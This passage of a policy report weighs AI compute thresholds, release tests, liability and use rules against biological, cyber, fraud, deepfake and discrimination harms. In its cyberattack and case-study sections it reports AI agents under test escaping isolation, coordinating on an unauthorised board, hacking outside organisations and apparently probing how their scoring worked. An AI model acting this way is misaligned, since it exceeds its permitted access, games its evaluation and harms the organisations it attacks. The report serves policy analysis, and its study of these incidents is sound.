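Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses both public and unpublished tests. It used them most recently for a general comparison in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a continually updated results page, has a later figure for hacking.

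| Evaluator and date | Open model | What the tests covered | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
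| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

The measured gap between V4 Pro and American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that no developer could have trained on. V4 Pro scored 97% on a school mathematics contest, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

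CAISI combines such results much as an examiner would. Each model has an ability score, each task has a difficulty score, and the difference between them gives the chance of success:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

V4 Pro's ability score was 800 and GPT-5.5's was 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. An eight-month lag can therefore mean a large difference in reliability, although this estimate assumes that one scale can describe every kind of task.

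The gap in hacking ability had narrowed by mid-2026 from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's October figure suggests that it hasn't kept narrowing, though the tests differ. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If the lag stayed at four to eight months, open models would match it between August and December 2026.

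All these figures compare open models with closed ones, so they understate the danger below the American thresholds. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, as McCandlish claims, then some models below those thresholds do not lag behind the frontier at all.

### Biology

Language models do very well on written biology tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that they outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and solving laboratory problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that untrained people with access to leading models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without access (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9).

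The best evidence on hands-on laboratory work is less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by the research organisation Active Site, reports a randomised trial run between June and August 2025. In it, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic code. One group could use leading language models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. The investigators did not know who was in which group.

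Of the participants with models, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without, or about four people against five. Participants with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that people were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task with a model, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models might have made people a quarter less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

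Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If the models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The participants were also novices, so the results can't show how much a model would help a trained biologist who wanted to do harm.

The models in the trial were about a year and a half old by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI has no compute estimate for most of the leading closed models of summer 2025. The result is still relevant to smaller models, because Kimi K2.5 matched the general ability of the mid-2025 leaders with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If it also matched their biological knowledge, the trial gives a rough idea of how much a model below the EU threshold could help a novice in early 2026. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of later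 models.

Users can remove an open model's refusals, and some open models refuse less to begin with. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models it tested, though CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

Specialised biological models pose a different risk, since their likely users are scientists. Evo 2, the DNA model described earlier, took at most 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and its predecessor, Evo 1, took about 1.3 × 10^22. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) adapted both to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. The models had a small, well-studied virus as a template, and experts chose and tested the designs. A virus that infects people would be a much harder project, but the experiment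 shows that models far below either threshold can design a complete working genome.

Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. To test how well this safeguard protects an open-weight model, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans. Fine-tuning reversed the safeguard, but the ability it restored was weak. The model became better at predicting the sequences of viruses it hadn't seen, but was only slightly better than chance at picking out mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity (it scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect answer 1).

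### Cyberattacks

AI agents entered real systems several times in 2026. METR investigated the largest case, in which agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

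Anthropic found similar failures in its own testing. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April. Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

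These intrusions were real, but neither company has published the training compute of the models involved, so the intrusions can't show what a sub-threshold model would do. They also happened during the developers' own tests, where an agent may have more computing power and fewer safeguards than one available to customers.

Hackers have used a smaller model in at least one confirmed case. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG that attackers had sent to Ukrainian government officials. The malware used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write commands for finding and copying files. Based on published figures, training that model took about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. The attackers could have written such commands themselves, so the model probably added little.

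Newer open models can do considerably more in tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the strongest American models step 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that it can succeed, but ten attempts are too few to estimate how often it would. The simulation gave the model initial access to the network, had no defenders, and did not penalize it for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directs it to and provides initial access. In a separate test on flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target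 in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did in about 20.

Low prices make it easier for attackers to retry. At advertised prices, AISI calculates that one attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although this won't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier.

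In a test closer to a real attack, reported on 29 October, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published as code but not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Users couldn't have prevented this by updating faster, because no update was available yet.

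Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls that overstated because hospitals can't change their methods in a week, as criminal gangs can.

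### Fraud and sexual images

Training a model to copy voices takes very little compute. F5-TTS, an open-weight speech model, trained on eight A100 chips for a little over a week. At full speed, eight A100s perform about 1.5 × 10^21 operations in a week, less than a six-thousandth of the EU threshold.

Criminals' earnings from such tools are harder to measure. In October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people accused of running romance scams with face-swapping software, and said the scams had taken about $46 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, reported in 2026 that scam operations that paid sellers of AI tools took in $3.2 million on average, compared with $719,000 for other operations. Some of that difference may be because bigger gangs buy more tools. Neither source identifies the models used, so neither shows how much of the money depended on small ones.

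Researchers can often identify the models used to make sexual images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 image models on public websites that users had adapted to depict a particular real person. Of these models, 96% depicted women. Together they had been downloaded nearly 15 million times, though this doesn't measure how many images people made or shared. Making one of these models took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. Many were described as intended for making sexual images, although many sites' rules and some laws forbid such images of real people.

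Many of the adapted models were built on Stable Diffusion. Its developers reported using 150,000 hours of A100 time for the first version, which is 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips ran at full speed and about 5 × 10^22 at a more realistic 30% of full speed. So that version probably falls below even the roughly 10^23 FLOP at which the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models begin.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos of abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Some of that rise may be due to more searching, and the charity usually can't tell which model made a video. In a survey of about 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, published by the charity Thorn in 2025, 6% said someone had made fake nude images of them. Such surveys depend on people being willing to answer and knowing that the images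 exist.

Large companies' tools can cause the same harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that xAI's Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026. xAI has not published the image model's training compute. The harm could spread so quickly because Grok was part of a social network with hundreds of millions of users.

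### Decisions about people

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that an American hospital used to choose patients for extra care. They had the software's scores and later medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, so they could check its predictions against what happened.

At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same help. If the hospital had chosen equally sick patients equally often, the share of enrolled patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

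The software predicted medical costs accurately, but its developer had chosen the wrong thing to predict, because American hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. When the researchers trained a version that also predicted health, the gap in illness fell by 84%.

The study covers one hospital and doesn't count the patients whose health suffered. The developer published no compute figure, but a score calculated from insurance records needs a tiny fraction of the compute that a language model does. The score would be far below any threshold, and a test for dangerous capabilities wouldn't have found anything wrong with it.

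### Harm shown, tested and inferred

| Kind of harm | Shown outside tests | Shown only in tests | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | No known case | Small models can help design viruses that infect bacteria | A small model could help someone make a human pathogen |
| Cyberattack | LAMEHUG used a small model for simple commands; agents of unknown compute broke into companies | Open models can write browser attacks and sometimes take over a simulated network | Criminals will use such models for large attacks |
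| Fraud | Scams with cloned faces and voices have taken millions | Small models can copy voices | Small models account for much of the loss |
| Sexual images | People have made and shared them with models far below both thresholds | None needed | The total number of victims |
| Decisions about people | A hospital's software passed over sicker Black patients | None needed | How common such errors are in other tools |

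The disagreement over compute thresholds mostly concerns the first two rows. Sacks and others who oppose new rules for smaller models should reconsider if novices using a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP do substantially better in the laboratory than novices with only the internet. They should also reconsider if investigators trace a damaging attack to such a model and show that the attackers could not have carried it out with older tools.

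Supporters of wider rules should be less worried if a larger trial with current models ruled out anything more than a small benefit. The trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. For cyberattacks, if losses grew no faster in the two years after open models match Mythos Preview than they did before, defenders would probably be keeping up.

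That would also support people who prefer to protect likely targets. They should change their minds if attackers regularly used downloadable models to exploit flaws before a repair could reach users, as Epoch AI did with Firefox. Better measurements of small models' abilities would settle little about sexual images and unfair decisions, because those harms are already established. It would be more useful to learn whether removing adapted models from websites, or auditing decision-making software, reduces the number of people harmed.

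By publishing the training compute of the models that broke into other organisations, OpenAI and Anthropic could show without any experiment whether the American thresholds cover them. If all of them were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the thresholds already cover the two companies' most dangerous known systems, and the remaining problem is what the laws require. If any used less, a model below the thresholds has already broken into a company.

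## Which rules would reach which model: four cases

A rule that covers an agent breaking into a company may do nothing about scam messages or unfair hiring. The four invented cases below test one version of each proposal:

- a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, with no test of company size
- duties on any company that spends over $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research
- rules on listed uses, such as hiring
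- a short test for dangerous abilities before release, with checks by hosting sites
- liability for harm
- protection of likely targets
- existing law, with nothing added

### A laboratory's efficient model

An American laboratory spends $4 billion a year on research. It trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below those of the American states. For three months before the laboratory sells access to the model, its engineers use it to write code and run experiments.

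If the states lowered their threshold to 10^25 FLOP, their rules would cover the laboratory, and the duties could begin before training because the laboratory can calculate its training compute in advance. The spending rule could start just as early, would cover the months of internal use, and would still apply if the next model took only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Under either rule, officials would mostly see what the laboratory reported.

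The other new rules would apply later. Writing code isn't a listed use, and a release test might come too late, since an agent could break out during the three months, as OpenAI's agents did in testing. Liability would begin only after a break-in. This laboratory could pay damages, but it might have a defence in Europe. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) cites the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, who notes that EU product law lets a manufacturer argue that it lost control of a product against its will. Until a court decided, the company under attack would depend on its own patches and backups.

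With no new rules, the laboratory would still have the EU's systemic-risk duties, but it is disputed whether these cover a model that only its developer uses. The European Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of the large pretraining run. Four members of the European Parliament say the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The law firm Weil, in *Are you a GPAI model provider*, considers internal use generally outside the Act, unless the model is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, gives four arguments for covering internal use, along with objections, including the Act's exception for scientific research.

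A real case may settle this question. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. Even if the Act applies, officials may not hear of an incident. Soares says OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The EU's AI Office can seek a model's withdrawal from the market, but that does little about a model that isn't yet on sale.

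### An open-weight model altered for fraud

A company outside the United States and the EU spends $80 million a year on research. It trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights. An anonymous group trains the model with another 10^21 FLOP to imitate bank staff, then uses it to trick people into transferring money.

Neither the compute threshold nor the spending rule covers anyone here. The group's extra training used one five-thousandth of the original training compute, far below the one-third that would make the group a new provider under the Commission's guidelines. A use rule would add little, because fraud is already a crime and the group won't register what it is doing.

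Release duties would apply to the developer and the hosting site, but a model whose harmful skill is convincing conversation would probably pass a test for help with weapons or hacking. The site could remove the altered version if the group uploaded it there, but neither the site nor a regulator would see it if the group kept it on its own computer.

A victim can't sue the group if she can't identify its members. She could sue the developer, but she would have to prove carelessness or a defect and then collect the money abroad. She can more easily turn to her bank. If she is British and sent £10,000 to another British account, the two banks would normally refund £5,000 each, regardless of where the group was or who trained the model.

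Under existing law, it is up to the police to find the group. The developer may also have duties in the EU, even without an office there. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include uploading it to a public repository. But if the model qualifies for the open-source exemption, those duties concern only copyright and training data.

### Enforcing rules against a developer abroad

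Officials have more power over a foreign developer when it wants customers in their country. DeepSeek responded very differently to regulators in Italy and South Korea.

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what personal data DeepSeek's chatbot collected. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian stores and was not subject to EU data law. The Garante found that registered users could still reach the service. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025).

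The ban was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026). DeepSeek didn't appoint a legal representative in the EU until May 2025, a week after a Greek regulator ordered it to. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider blocking the app in Germany, but neither blocked it.

In South Korea, DeepSeek admitted it had overlooked local law. It withdrew its app from Korean stores in February 2025, stopped sending users' prompts to a Chinese company and published a privacy policy in Korean. The app returned after ten weeks. Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek took the Korean regulator more seriously than European ones because the Korean regulator had previously ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. They also think the Korean market may have been worth more to DeepSeek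 than any single European one. But DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and was dealing with many regulators at once, so some of the delay in Europe may not have been deliberate.

DeepSeek did cooperate with Italy's consumer authority, which was investigating whether it warned users about false answers. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the authority ended the case in return for binding commitments. The authority made no finding of infringement and imposed no fine, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026). A warning about errors takes little work to add, so the case shows little about how DeepSeek would respond to a demanding safety requirement.

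The Garante's order covers the service DeepSeek runs. Someone in Rome who runs the downloaded weights at home sends DeepSeek no data, so the order doesn't affect them. Christakis and Raj cite American government figures showing that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose 960% in the nine months after R1's release. Use of the service stayed low in Europe and North America, though security warnings and employers' bans may partly explain this.

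Under the AI Act, the EU can fine a foreign developer or bar it from the EU market, as AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) explains. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself. But the office has only about 125 staff, and another government can delay its access to a model. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export orders.

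### A university's biological model

A university uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model on the DNA of viruses and bacteria. The university wants to publish the weights so that other scientists can design treatments.

The model's training compute is a tenth of the 10^25 threshold, and the university spends far less than $1 billion on general-purpose AI. Legislators could cover the model before training began by restoring the American threshold of 10^23 for biological models. The EU's existing duties may not apply, because a model that handles only DNA may not count as general-purpose and the university could claim the exception for scientific research. The EU's Annex III also does not list designing treatments as a high-risk use.

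A release test suits this case better, since the university has a finished model and knows which viruses are in its training data. At the price DeepSeek gave for V3, the training run would cost about $1.7 million. A $20,000 test would add about 1% to that, and full duties costing $500,000 would add about 30%. A regulator could read the results before publication. But someone could later train the model on viruses the university had left out, as researchers did with Evo 2. The university could instead keep the model on its own servers and vet each user, though this would make the model less useful to other scientists.

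If an attacker used the model to make a pathogen, the victims could easily identify the university, but they would have to prove that its model had helped. American public universities are also partly immune from lawsuits, and no university could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

DNA suppliers could stop the attacker without knowing he had used a model. But the new American screening rules don't apply to private buyers, so existing law might punish him but not stop him from getting the DNA.

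### A small company's hiring agent

A company of 20 people earns €3 million a year from an agent that ranks job applicants for European employers. It built the agent on an open-weight model that another developer trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the EU and American thresholds. The agent gives low scores to women who have taken career breaks.

Neither the 10^25 threshold nor the spending rule covers anyone in this case. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would add duties for the model's developer but not for the company that built the agent. A release test would also apply to the developer, and a test for dangerous abilities wouldn't detect the bias.

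Rules on use do cover this case. From 2 December 2027, the company must meet the EU's duties for providers of high-risk systems, and the employers must meet those for deployers. According to Mondaq, national authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, while the AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. The national authority could demand the agent's technical documents and logs, though it might not notice a company that never registered. Based on the 2021 estimate, building a quality-management system could cost the company €193,000 to €330,000, or 6% to 11% of its yearly revenue.

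Discrimination law already lets a rejected applicant sue the employer, if she finds out why she was rejected. She can do so even if the company is abroad or has no money. If 2,000 women each won €5,000, the €10 million total would be more than three times the company's annual revenue. No equivalent of a software patch exists to protect applicants, but the employer can have a person review the rankings.

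### The results together

The last four columns show who would have duties or could be sued in each case.

| Option | When it begins | What officials can see | Laboratory's model | Fraud model | University's model | Hiring agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Before training | Compute totals and safety reports | Laboratory | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Spending over $1 billion | Before training | Spending, internal use and safety reports | Laboratory | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
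| Rules on listed uses | At sale or use | Registrations, documents and logs | Nobody during internal use | Nobody likely to comply | Nobody | Company and employers |
| Release duties | Before release | Test results and hosts' records | Laboratory, but only before sale | Developer and hosting site | University | Model's developer, but the test misses bias |
| Liability | After harm | Evidence from the lawsuit | Laboratory | Developer, with little chance of payment | University, if victims can trace the harm | Employers, and the company if it can pay |
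| Protecting targets | Before or during an attack | Payments, DNA orders and repairs | Owners of vulnerable systems | Banks and telephone companies | DNA suppliers | Nobody |
| Existing law only | Mostly after harm | Complaints and police evidence | Laboratory, with its EU duties in dispute | Fraudsters, if police find them | Attacker, if police find him | Employers |

A rule that applies before training has to be based on a guess about how dangerous the model will be, so the laboratory may pay for safety work on a model that turns out to be harmless. Liability avoids that cost, but for the university's model it might apply only after an epidemic. Waiting until harm occurs is easier to justify when a court can correct much of it, as it can when an employer unfairly rejects a job applicant.

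Wider rules catch more dangerous models, but most of the added cost falls on harmless ones. In the earlier screening example, 10 of the 1,000 models released each year were dangerous. If full duties cost $500,000 per model, a narrow rule covering 20 models, 4 of them dangerous, would cost $10 million, and covering all 1,000 would cost $500 million. Giving every model a $20,000 test and examining only those with worrying results would cover 9 of the 10 dangerous models for about $49 million, assuming the example's error rates. Covering the tenth would cost about $450 million more. That might be worthwhile if the model could cause an epidemic, but not if it could do only modest damage. The test would still miss the fraud model and the biased hiring agent.

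With a fixed number, developers know in advance whether a law applies to them, but the number goes out of date. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model as capable as the laboratory's would take less than 10^25 FLOP to train after about 18 months. Officials who judge each model can keep up with such changes, but their decisions are harder for developers to predict, as Anthropic found when it received Lutnick's letter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

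### Which options work together

Compulsory release tests strengthen liability because they give victims evidence that developers might otherwise avoid collecting. Rules on use work better if the model's developer must tell the hiring company about the model's limits. A short delay before the university publishes its weights could give DNA suppliers time to update their screening.

A legal safe harbour can weaken liability. In the earlier liability example, a $200,000 precaution reduced expected damages by $500,000 for a developer with $1 billion in assets, if victims always won. If a law protected any developer that passed a $20,000 test, this developer could pay for the test, skip the precaution and owe nothing after an accident. Legislators could avoid this by requiring the precaution as a condition of protection, but they would have to know about it in advance. The safe harbours that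 Bommasani and colleagues recommend are for outside evaluators, and could strengthen liability by letting them look for faults with less fear of being sued.

Limits on open release can also make it harder for targets to defend themselves. A law that blocked the publication of GLM-5.2 might have kept some criminals from using the model, but Hugging Face would have needed another tool against OpenAI's agents.
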